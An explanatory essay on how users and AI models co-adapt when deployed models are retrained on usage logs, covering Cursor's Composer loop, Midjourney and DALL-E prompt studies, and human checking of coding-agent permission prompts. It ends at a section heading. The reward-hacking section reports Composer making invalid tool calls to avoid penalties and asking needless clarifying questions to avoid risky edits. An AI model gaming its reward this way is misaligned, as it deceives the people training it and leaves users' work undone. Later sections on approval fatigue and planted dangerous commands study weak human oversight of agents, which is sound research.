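# How users and AI models adapt to each other when models are trained on their own use

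## How a deployed model is trained on what its users do

The makers of many AI products release a model, record what people do with its outputs and train the next version on those records. This cycle is a *deployment training loop*. For example, when a programmer keeps a suggested function, or deletes it and writes another, the product's maker can treat that choice as a judgment of the suggestion and train the model on it. A judgment inferred from behaviour is a *usage-derived label*.

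Such labels cost little, and they come from people doing real work. But these people change as they use the model. A programmer new to an assistant may read every line it writes. Six months later, the same programmer may have learned which requests it handles well, word them to suit it, and skim the results. The programmer presses the same key to accept a suggestion in both periods, and the log records the same event. Training that ignores the change in behavior treats the later acceptances like the early ones, and users then adjust to the resulting model.

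### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in how an app displays dates. The assistant runs on a *checkpoint*, a saved and fixed set of weights, which are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The assistant changes two files. The developer runs the app, keeps the first change, rewrites the second by hand and types "you broke the time zones".

The editor logs these events, and the company writes a rule for judging the model's outputs from them. The rule might count the first change as good because it survived and the second as bad because the developer replaced it, then lower the rating of the whole exchange because of the complaint. The training team can use the result as a label that marks outputs as examples to imitate or avoid. Or it can use the result as a reward, a number that reinforcement learning uses to make high-scoring outputs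 more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Either method produces a new checkpoint. If it passes the team's tests, it handles the developer's next request.

Information can be lost at two points in this chain. The developer may not notice a problem, or the company's rule may assign the wrong meaning to what the developer did. Common signals differ in how prone they are to each failure.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves out |
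|---|---|---|
| Rating (thumbs up or down) | The user's stated opinion of one reply | Everyone who did not click, and whether the rater checked anything first |
| Acceptance | The user let the output into the file or document | Whether they read it, and whether they meant to repair it later |
| Later edits | Which parts the user changed, and into what | The reason: a bug fix, a matter of taste and a new requirement look alike |
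| Persistence | The code is still in the codebase after some time | Whether it works, and whether anyone has looked at it since |
| Follow-up complaint | A fault that the user noticed and bothered to mention | Faults nobody saw, and users who gave up or fixed things silently |
| Permission approval | The user let an agent run a command or change a file | Whether they read the request, and how the action turned out, since approval comes first |

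Every signal in the table except the rating counts as favourable when the user does nothing or presses the quickest key, so an inattentive user looks the same as a satisfied one. Combining signals helps somewhat, because a complaint can override a hasty acceptance. But complaints, edits and deletions all depend on the same user noticing the fault, so an error the user misses tends to count as favourable on every signal.

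### Cursor's loop

Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, runs such a loop for Composer, its own coding model. SpaceX now owns the company, as Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but the published accounts of Composer's training use the older name.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). Software in the editor turns users' actions into signals, which data pipelines carry to the training system. Each round uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The team calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights from the feedback implied by users' behaviour. It then tests the updated version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. A round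 takes about five hours, so users can use several versions of Composer in a day. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

The speed keeps the data *on-policy*, which means that the model being trained is also the one that produced the outputs. Jackson and colleagues write that older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the reward is noisy, and the team needs large batches to see any progress.

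A user's verdict from this afternoon is about this afternoon's checkpoint, but the user may have formed their ways of working over months of using earlier ones. Nobody has time to adapt to a version that lasts five hours, but people can adapt to *model habits*, the features that recur in the output across versions. These habits can be right or wrong, such as a library the model often uses or a mistake it often makes.

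As evidence that the method works, Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old. The test ran behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. With the new version, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. They do not say how many people took part, how long an edit had to survive, or whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

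Because both groups use the product over the same days, a general drift in users' habits cannot produce a difference between them. But the comparison can miss a drift that affects both groups. If everyone has stopped noticing a certain kind of error, a version that makes more of those errors will do no worse on persistence or complaints. Latency is the only one of the three measures that doesn't depend on users' judgement, and it may have affected the other two, since people who get a quick answer could well complain less about it.

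Tests before release provide a second, partly independent measure of the model. They include CursorBench, an internal benchmark that, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), takes its tasks from the real coding sessions of the company's own engineers. Its requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the two public sets used for comparison. The scores come from a grading procedure instead of users' clicks, which gives the training loop the separate check it needs. However, the tasks come from people who use the tool all the time and whose way of asking may already suit it. The test material can also leak into training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* acknowledges in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase accidentally entered that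 model's training data and gave it an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench.

### Why train on real users at all

The usual alternative is simulation, which Cursor also relies on heavily. Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning in artificial coding sessions that imitate the product. It rewarded correct, succinct and well-engineered code, along with good style and communication, and penalized lapses such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. Jackson and colleagues grant that this approach has worked very well, but object that a computer is far easier to simulate than the person using it. Some researchers build models that simulate the user, but the trained system inherits those models' errors. Training on real sessions removes that source of error. Cursor's Federico Cassano also points out in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model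 can sometimes tell that its environment is fake, a problem that real sessions avoid.

The argument is sound when it compares a flawed simulated user with a real one at a single moment. Over a longer period, the simulated user has the advantage that it doesn't change. A team can rerun it next year and compare the results, but by then the real users will have changed after a year of using Composer.

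Cursor also expects feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs in the background. Composer currently gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but people may return to these longer jobs only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect their verdicts to be rarer but "crisper", because they will concern a complete outcome. How crisp they are will depend on how closely people examine that outcome. Someone who returns to several hundred changed lines and a note that all tests pass has much more to judge, and perhaps no more time to judge it.

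### Whose sessions enter the loop

A provider's terms determine which users' data can be used to train the model. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* as of June 2026, before the sale to SpaceX went through, Cursor does not train on data from customers who enable Privacy Mode. With the mode off, Cursor may store code, prompts and "editor actions" and train its models on them. The editor actions make it possible to label suggestions by whether users accept and keep them. Zed, a rival code editor, has stricter terms, which allow training on customer data only if the customer explicitly opts in.

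Both arrangements make the sample of users selective. If a bank forbids training on its code, its engineers contribute no labels, however carefully they review what the assistant writes, while a hobbyist's quick acceptances may all count. To learn how attentive its labellers are, a team has to measure the users whose data it is allowed to train on, who can be quite different from the average customer.

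A model can also learn directly from user sessions, rather than through reward. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, on what Cursor describes as trillions of tokens of its data, including exchanges between developers and agents. If experienced users have changed how they write requests, the model learns from those changed requests as typical examples.

### When the model games the reward

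Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well for a bad reason, which engineers call *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed, which let it avoid the negative reward. Training could have produced this behavior without any planning by the model. On hard tasks, most valid attempts would have been penalized and become less likely, while invalid calls, which drew no penalty, would have made up a growing share. On easy tasks, valid attempts would have earned rewards and replaced the invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

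In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function would ever have made asking worse than editing. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

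Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about training on real use. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. If the reward truly captures what users want, they argue, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The argument depends on that condition, and users can object only to what they notice. In the one case where the post explains how the problem was found, the evidence was a chart of editing rates, and the post doesn't mention complaints.

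Neither case required any change in the users. The fault lay in the rule that turned their behaviour into a reward, and engineers could fix it by rewriting the rule. Simulated training produces the same problem without users. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Cursor's warning that Composer 2.5, trained on 25 times more synthetic data than its predecessor, was more prone to reward hacking as a result.

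A training signal can also become less reliable while the model and the reward rule stay the same, if users start catching fewer errors. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and users catch 8 of those errors and accept everything else. They accept 92 answers, 2 of them wrong. A year later they catch only 4 errors, so they accept 96 answers, 6 of them wrong. The dashboard shows this as an improvement. The reward rule still records acceptance correctly, but an accepted answer is now less likely to be right.

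A team can tell the two problems apart by keeping a single checkpoint in service for some users over several weeks. Because the checkpoint's weights don't change, any drift in the signal must come from the users or the tasks they bring. A training loop that replaces its model every five hours doesn't allow this comparison unless the team deliberately keeps an old checkpoint in service.

### Co-adaptation

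Engineers knew about such loops long before chatbots. In 2015, drawing on Google's experience with live systems, Sculley, Holt and colleagues distinguished two kinds in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In a *direct feedback loop*, a model influences which data it will later train on. In a *hidden feedback loop*, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, if one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, a change to either program alters visitors' clicks on both products and reviews. They added that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually. To counter direct loops, they suggested adding some randomisation or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence.

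A deployment training loop is direct in their sense, because users can only judge what the model shows them. An assistant that always uses the same library gets no feedback on the alternatives. The loop can also have a hidden side. A developer who learned to skim the output of one company's assistant will probably skim another's too, which lowers the quality of the second company's labels even though its assistant didn't cause the habit.

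A decade later, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, proposed making the mutual influence of people and algorithms its own field of study. Their main examples are recommender systems, where users' choices train the recommender and its suggestions shape their next choices. One study they discuss, by Ensign and co-workers, simulated a system that sends police to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers found more crime where they went, their reports were used in the next prediction, and the simulated map of crime moved away from the historical record. Pedreschi and colleagues say evidence from real platforms is thin because the available data typically show what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand, and because outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Cursor's post is unusual in publishing its retraining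 interval.

For a single product, the narrower term *co-adaptation* is enough. Users adjust to the model, and the model is then trained on their adjusted behavior. For example, developers might learn to ask for "a minimal change" because the assistant otherwise rewrites whole files. The next version is trained mostly on such requests, so it never learns to limit its changes without being asked.

As users adjust to a model, they check its work less, which can be foolish or sensible. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it fails to flag. For example, a developer might see a test fail and accept the assistant's assurance that the failure is unrelated. *Calibrated reliance* means checking less where the model is reliable and more where it is not, as when someone skims routine test code but reads every line of a change to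 the customer database. Calibrated reliance is good for the user, but it still makes the training signal less accurate, because the few errors in the work that people sensibly skim are rated as good work.

The harm done by wrong labels depends on how they are distributed. *Independent label noise* consists of unrelated errors, as when one user rejects a good answer by misclicking and another accepts a bad one while distracted. With enough data, these errors largely average out. *Correlated label noise* consists of errors that fall on the same kinds of output across many users. If the assistant regularly omits time zones and the code looks fine without them, thousands of people will approve the same mistake, and training on more sessions will reinforce it. Cursor's plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations could make this worse, since colleagues who share a codebase and a tool are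 likely to miss the same mistakes.

Users of a retrained model can change how they write prompts and how they check answers, and each change affects the logs differently. As users learn which wordings work, the logs fill with requests that suit the model. The clumsy or vague requests that a newcomer would write become rare, and so do the failures they would have exposed. The *detection rate*, the chance that a user notices and rejects a wrong output, may also fall, as it did in the example of the 96 accepted answers.

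Finally, users may grow used to the model's habits and take them for the proper way to do things. They may then reject a correct output only because it departs from the usual style, a risk called the *unfamiliarity penalty*. A checkpoint that writes better code in an unfamiliar style could therefore lose an A/B test to the version it should replace.

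## Measuring how users change their prompts to suit the model

Image generators show clearly how people adjust their requests, because users often rewrite a prompt many times to get one picture. In early 2023, users of the image generator Midjourney did this publicly on the company's Discord chat server. A user typed a description, a bot replied with four images, and the user could then "upscale" one (request a high-resolution version). Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected about five weeks of this traffic for *Human Learning by Model Feedback*. They treated an upscale as a sign of satisfaction, which makes it a usage-derived label much like an accepted edit. The label is imperfect, since some people upscale a picture because it is comically bad.

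### What Midjourney users changed

The team dropped non-English prompts and prompts with reference images, which left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. It then grouped these into 107,051 *threads*, runs of consecutive prompts aimed at the same picture. It put two neighbouring prompts in the same thread if one contained the other or if they shared enough words. The resulting threads agreed well with those the researchers had marked by hand. Users upscaled images from a quarter of the prompts.

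Upscaled prompts differed from the rest in several ways, and prompts moved in the same direction as a thread went on.

| Feature of the prompt | Upscaled | Not upscaled | Trend along a thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 | Up |
| Words per sentence | 14.19 | 12.63 | Up |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 6.19 | 6.00 | Up |
| "Magic words", relative to length | 0.109 | 0.096 | Up, after an early dip |
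| Repeated words, relative to length | 0.040 | 0.035 | Up |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 | Down |

The "magic words" are 175 terms, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", that are common in prompts but add little to the description of a scene. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so a low value means predictable wording. The researchers plotted the trends using only the 645 threads with ten or more prompts, so that the same threads contributed at every step. They treated Midjourney as fixed within a thread, so only the user could adapt.

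Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider two explanations for why users change their prompts, and find some support for both. The first is that users may see from a picture that they left out details, and add them. Longer prompts, longer sentences and more deeply nested grammar fit this explanation. The second is that users may adopt model-like language, which is wording that gets better pictures whether or not it adds information. Evidence for this includes magic words, repeated words and lower perplexity.

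The evidence for model-like language varies in quality. Perplexity is the weakest evidence, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway. The researchers also calculated it with GPT-2, an old language model, so it measures how predictable the wording is to GPT-2 and is only indirect evidence of what Midjourney handles well. The magic words are better evidence, since they increased even relative to prompt length. But online communities recommended these words, and users may have copied them from one another without learning anything from the images. The explanation that users were adding details they had left out is also incomplete, because more exact descriptions would presumably use more concrete words, yet upscaled prompts were no more concrete than the others.

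Prompts also converged on a similar length. Threads in which prompts got longer had started with shorter prompts than threads in which they got shorter, but both groups ended in a similar range. This is partly an effect of sorting threads by whether their prompts grew, since an unusually short first prompt has more room to grow. But if lengths had only fluctuated at random, the group that started with shorter prompts would have ended with longer ones. Omitted details alone are hard to square with the threads that shrank, because someone who only adds details has no reason to shorten a long prompt.

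All these effects are small. A classifier that saw only the prompt was 58.2% accurate at guessing whether the user had upscaled the result, compared with 50% by chance. The 645 long threads make up 0.6% of the total and come from unusually persistent people, perhaps those who kept getting disappointing images. Some of the analyses gave similar results on data from Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that training on upscaled prompts could make a model favour the adapted wording even more, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

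### How much of an improvement comes from the prompts

The Midjourney logs can't show how much the rewording helped, or whether it would have helped with a different model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,893 people recruited online. Each participant had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture and could earn a bonus for a close match. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which model they had. A neural network scored each prompt by how similar the generated images were to the target, averaged over ten images.

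People with plain DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 points higher on similarity, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, which suggests that the extra words were description and not filler.

To divide the gain between model and prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts again on both models. Let Q(m, p) be the average score when model m runs prompts written for model p. Then:

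Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

The first bracket is the *model effect*, the gain from a better model with the prompts held fixed. The second is the *prompting effect*, the further gain from prompts written for that model. The table shows the score for each combination of model and prompts, relative to DALL-E 2 with prompts written by its own users.

| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
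|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.0164 |

By this calculation, the model accounts for 51% of the improvement and the prompts for the other 49%. This split assumes that the model is upgraded first. If the prompts change first, they contribute 0.0020 and the model contributes 0.0144. Much of the gain required both changes, because DALL-E 2 apparently couldn't make use of the extra description.

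Teams often test a new checkpoint on prompts from last month's logs. In this experiment, such a test would have measured only about half of the improvement that users eventually got. It could also put the new checkpoint at a disadvantage if users had carefully fitted the logged prompts to the old model. Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often by adding details that the user didn't want. Products that rewrite prompts should log both the original and the rewritten version, because users adapt to the rewriter as well as to the model.

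The experiment covers one upgrade, one kind of task and sessions of about 20 minutes, and the model did not learn from the participants. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) studied a loop in which users and model both changed. People played a cooperative card-collecting game with an automated partner, typed instructions to it and pressed a positive or negative button as it moved. The researchers retrained the partner on this feedback over 11 rounds, and the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points.

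Some of that rise could have come from players learning to give clearer orders. Suhr and Artzi therefore retested the first and last versions of the model after the main experiment. If the first version did better with practised players than it had originally, practice would explain the difference. They found that user adaptation accounted for part of the measured gain, but the model had improved well beyond that.

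### Chat and coding

Chat users seem to adapt less than people who use image generators, or at least to stop sooner. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyses about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing them. It separates the task from the phrasing around it, such as "can you" or "I need". People kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate, but within about five sessions the average user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. The trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled each user's sessions, so it depends on their order.

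Chatbot users did not settle on the same phrasing. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is partly because chatbots give passable answers even to clumsy requests, so users have little reason to improve them. The effects of a poor prompt are easier to see in a generated image, which may be why Midjourney users moved toward prompts of similar length.

Chat users also show little sign of being unusually quick to pick up the model's wording. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more often people use a type of word right after their partner has used it. On function words, such as articles and pronouns, WildChat users scored 0.035, while people talking to other people scored between 0.020 and 0.036. On common nouns, WildChat users scored 0.141, compared with 0.103 to 0.132 for people talking to other people. ChatGPT copied its users far more, scoring 0.068 on function words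 and 0.442 on common nouns. These results count against a strong drift toward model-like vocabulary, at least within a conversation, but they don't rule out slower changes over months or changes in what people ask for.

Over a longer period, a change in the average prompt can come mostly from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Sentence length, a rough measure of complexity, grew by about half across the service, but individual users' messages became only 6 to 10% more complex. People who joined later wrote differently from the start. Heavy users also differed from light users early on, so most of the gap between them did not come from practice.

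That finding makes it harder to interpret a gap that Anthropic (2026) found in its Economic Index report on learning curves. In one week of February 2026, people who had signed up for the chatbot Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after also accounting for the model, type of use and country. Anthropic regards this as consistent with learning by doing. But early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, the sample leaves out everyone who tried Claude and quit, and Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded.

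There is less evidence on coding prompts. *Prompt Coach* (2026), an evaluation of an automated tutor for professional developers, found almost no relation between years of programming and prompt quality (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match). So a team that groups users by experience should use time with the assistant rather than years of programming. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) reports that developers sent fewer prompts per conversation as a project went on. They may have learned to ask well the first time, but they may also have had easier work left or given up sooner on poor answers.

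*The Prompt Triangle* (2026) proposes a test of how coding prompts vary with experience. It predicts that more experienced developers devote more of their prompts to describing the specific solution they want. If so, their logs will contain fewer cases where the model had to choose an approach.

### Effects on the training set

Even modest changes in how users write prompts can distort what a model learns. Suppose a model handles 90% of structured requests correctly but only 50% of vague requests for the same job. At release, users make equal numbers of each, and 30 of every 100 requests fail. A year later, 90 of every 100 requests are structured and only 14 fail, although the model hasn't changed. Failures on vague requests have fallen from 25 to 5 per 100 total requests, so the log has a fifth as many examples of them for the model to learn from. A new user who words half their requests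 vaguely will still see 30 of every 100 fail.

Even if every label in this example is correct, structured requests still make up most of the log. Collecting more sessions from the same users or retraining faster would not change that.

Some training methods adjust for changes in the model but not for changes in its users. Suhr and Artzi, for instance, gave less weight to a past action if the current model was less likely to take it than the version that took it. This weighting can't restore instructions that users have stopped giving.

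Abandoned tasks are harder to notice because they eventually disappear from the log. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to restructure a database, rejects two bad results and does such jobs by hand from then on. The log contains the two rejections but no later requests of this kind. If the team trains the model only on recent data, the rejections soon drop out too. The acceptance rate rises because the failed task is no longer counted, and the next checkpoint gets no feedback on it.

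Hicke and Tomlinson found that users' conversations came to cover 10 to 30% fewer distinct purposes and subject areas over their time with Copilot, a pattern that could include such cases. This is consistent with the steady supply of new tasks in WildChat, because a person can keep making new requests within a shrinking set of subjects. The narrowing may be harmless, since people may have tried many things out of curiosity and kept the useful ones. Counting subjects doesn't show whether users dropped a task because they no longer needed it or because they no longer trusted the model to do it. In WildChat, the less active users instead branched out over time.

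### How to measure prompt change

A team can begin by grouping users by the month they joined and following each group from its first session. It would track the length of prompts, the variety of phrasing and the range of tasks, holding the number of conversations constant because people who use the product less will cover fewer subjects. Following the same people avoids a problem with population averages, which can shift just because new users join. Shuffling each person's sessions, as Zhu and colleagues did, tests whether a trend depends on their order.

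Following cohorts can't separate the effect of practice from the effects of other changes over the same months, including changes to the model. A user's length of use is today's date minus the joining date, so the team can't estimate the effects of practice, calendar time and joining date separately unless it makes an extra assumption or holds the checkpoint fixed for some users. It should also keep the early sessions of people who later quit. In WildChat, people who varied their phrasing more in their first few sessions used the service for longer, so those who remained after a year were already different in their first sessions.

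Comparing experienced and new users in the same week controls for changes in the model, provided both groups get the same checkpoint. But it can't separate learning from differences between the kinds of people who joined early and late, which is also the problem with the gap Anthropic reported. If the experienced users already wrote the same way in their first weeks, practice doesn't explain the difference. Tests or independent graders should measure success, because experienced users may accept more answers only because they check less.

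New users' prompts aren't a neutral baseline, since many new users have already used other chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to AI assistants, and 5.3% higher for grammar. People may therefore adjust even their first prompt to what they expect of a machine.

A team can test whether users are writing clearer prompts or just adapting to one model by replaying old and new prompts on both the product's model and an unrelated one. It should pair prompts for the same tasks, restore the files and other context that went with them, and score the results independently. If the new prompts do better on both models, users have probably learned to supply missing information, but if they do better only on the product's model, users have probably learned its peculiarities.

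The unrelated model should be at least as capable as the team's own. DALL-E 3 users' prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so a team that looked only at that result could have mistaken useful description for wording that suited only DALL-E 3. Models from different companies also share training data and tendencies, so a prompt can suit both for reasons unrelated to clarity. The replay also leaves out requests that users never made.

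The team has to ask users about the prompts they no longer send. A survey can ask which tasks they have stopped giving to the assistant and why, and request an example. The reasons matter because users may stop when the model fails at a task, when they no longer need it done or when they take it to a competitor. The team can use the log to choose whom to ask, such as people who tried a kind of task once or twice, rejected the results and never tried it again. The survey should also include people who have left the product altogether, since they may have the most to report, although people forget what they gave up on.

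The team can then run the collected tasks on the current model. If the model still fails, it has a weakness that doesn't appear in the log. If it now succeeds, users are avoiding a fault that no longer exists, and the team can tell them so.

Users may return to some of these tasks on their own when a prominent new version comes out. Zhu and colleagues looked at 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that their phrasing, which had settled, began to vary again. This is only a hint, because these people had chosen to switch and the study measured their wording, not their tasks. But the weeks after an announced release could be a good time to look for requests that users had given up on. If a product changes every few hours without notice, users have no announced release to prompt them to try again.

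## Measuring how checking declines with use

A team can use logged prompts to compare last year's requests with this year's. But the logs don't show how carefully users checked the outputs they approved, so the team can tell a careful approval from a careless one only if it already knows that the output was wrong.

### Why people stop checking reliable output

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models, in settings such as aviation, where people supervise machines that seldom fail. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments. Earlier researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from *complacency*, which means watching a usually reliable system too loosely to catch its failures. The paper combines the two in one model centred on attention. It concludes that complacency occurs when people do several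 tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A developer who answers an agent's permission requests while reviewing a colleague's code is in that position.

As a model becomes more reliable, checking its work becomes less rewarding. Suppose a user takes a minute to read each suggested change. If one change in ten is wrong, the user finds a fault about every ten minutes. If the model improves until one in 200 is wrong, the user finds a fault about every three hours and twenty minutes. Each check takes as long as before but almost never finds anything, so people turn to work where their attention is more useful. They then accept the faulty change because it looks like the 199 good ones.

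Users who check less as a model improves may well be better off. If one output in ten is wrong and a user catches 80% of the errors, 4 wrong outputs in every 200 get through. If the error rate then falls to one in 200, fewer than 1 in 200 gets through even if the user catches only 5% of the errors. But 95% of the remaining errors are now logged as good work.

An assistant can also fail by leaving something out. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency. A coding agent might propose a command that deletes the wrong folder, or leave a skipped test out of its summary. Wickens and colleagues looked at the first failure after people had repeatedly used automation that worked. That timing matters for any measurement because a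 person who has just caught one mistake will probably look harder for the next.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions are common when models are trained on their own use, because accepting a suggestion takes one keypress while correcting it takes work, and people who dislike AI are less likely to become regular users. Bengio and colleagues add that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and that long-term evidence is lacking.

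Low detection doesn't always mean low attention. It helps to split the detection rate into two parts:

v = a × d

Here *a* is the chance that a user examines a wrong output, and *d* is the chance that they recognise and reject it once they examine it. Skill affects *d*. In one study that Bengio and colleagues discuss, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

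The display also affects *d*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A user can read that prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action, so telling users to concentrate would raise *a* without raising *d*.

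### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of single permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

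Anthropic takes the 97% to mean that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 requests in 100 are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% as well. Let *e* be the share of requests that are wrong, and *r* the share of correct requests that users reject for any reason. Then:

approval rate = 1 − ev − (1 − e)r

The log gives only the approval rate, and many combinations of *e*, *v* and *r* produce the same rate. Suppose three developers each receive 1,000 requests, 40 of them wrong. Of those 40, 20 are risky (such as changes to a live database) and 20 are routine.

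| Developer | Wrong risky requests rejected (of 20) | Wrong routine requests rejected (of 20) | Correct requests rejected (of 960) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrates on risky requests | 18 | 2 | 10 | 97% |
| Notices only familiar, harmless faults | 2 | 18 | 10 | 97% |
| Hardly checks | 1 | 1 | 28 | 97% |

The developer who concentrates on risky requests shows calibrated reliance. The developer who hardly checks approves 38 of the 40 wrong requests and rejects the rest mostly because of taste or a change of mind. The developer who notices only harmless faults detects 50% of faults overall, as the careful developer does, but misses nearly all the dangerous ones. A team therefore needs to measure *v* separately for risky and routine outputs.

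The gap between plans and permissions may show that users check plans more carefully, as Anthropic interprets it, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan made 16 independent decisions and users objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject about 39% of plans without looking any harder at them. Under either explanation, the gap shows that users don't approve everything they are shown.

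Approval rates can also change when users change which prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and most of them had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Suppose a user rejects 3 requests in 100 and then writes a rule that approves 80 of the safe ones. The user now sees 20 prompts and rejects 3, so the approval rate on displayed prompts falls from 97% to 85% even though the user's judgement hasn't changed. Logs should therefore distinguish approvals by a person from approvals by a rule, because nobody judges the individual command when a rule approves it.

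### Anthropic's test with planted commands

A planted error removes much of the ambiguity, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

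The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%, with a sampling margin of about 2 percentage points either way. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The late figure is close to the 3% of permission requests that ordinary Claude Code users reject. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ. But if the testers rejected harmless prompts at a similar rate, most of their late "catches" could have been rejections they would have made anyway.

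The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. A developer who could lose a week of unsaved work might well read more closely. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual.

The drop within sessions is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each session-length group. If the late group had 100 people, then five caught the command, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If it did not, testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

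Anthropic published the results to justify auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. A low score for human reviewers supports that change, and Anthropic also chose the commands, the setting and the measure of success. The experiment is good evidence that people miss planted commands in long runs of prompts, but its 13.6% is a poor estimate of *v* for another product, or even for Claude Code users working on their own projects.

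### Whether experienced users check less or check differently

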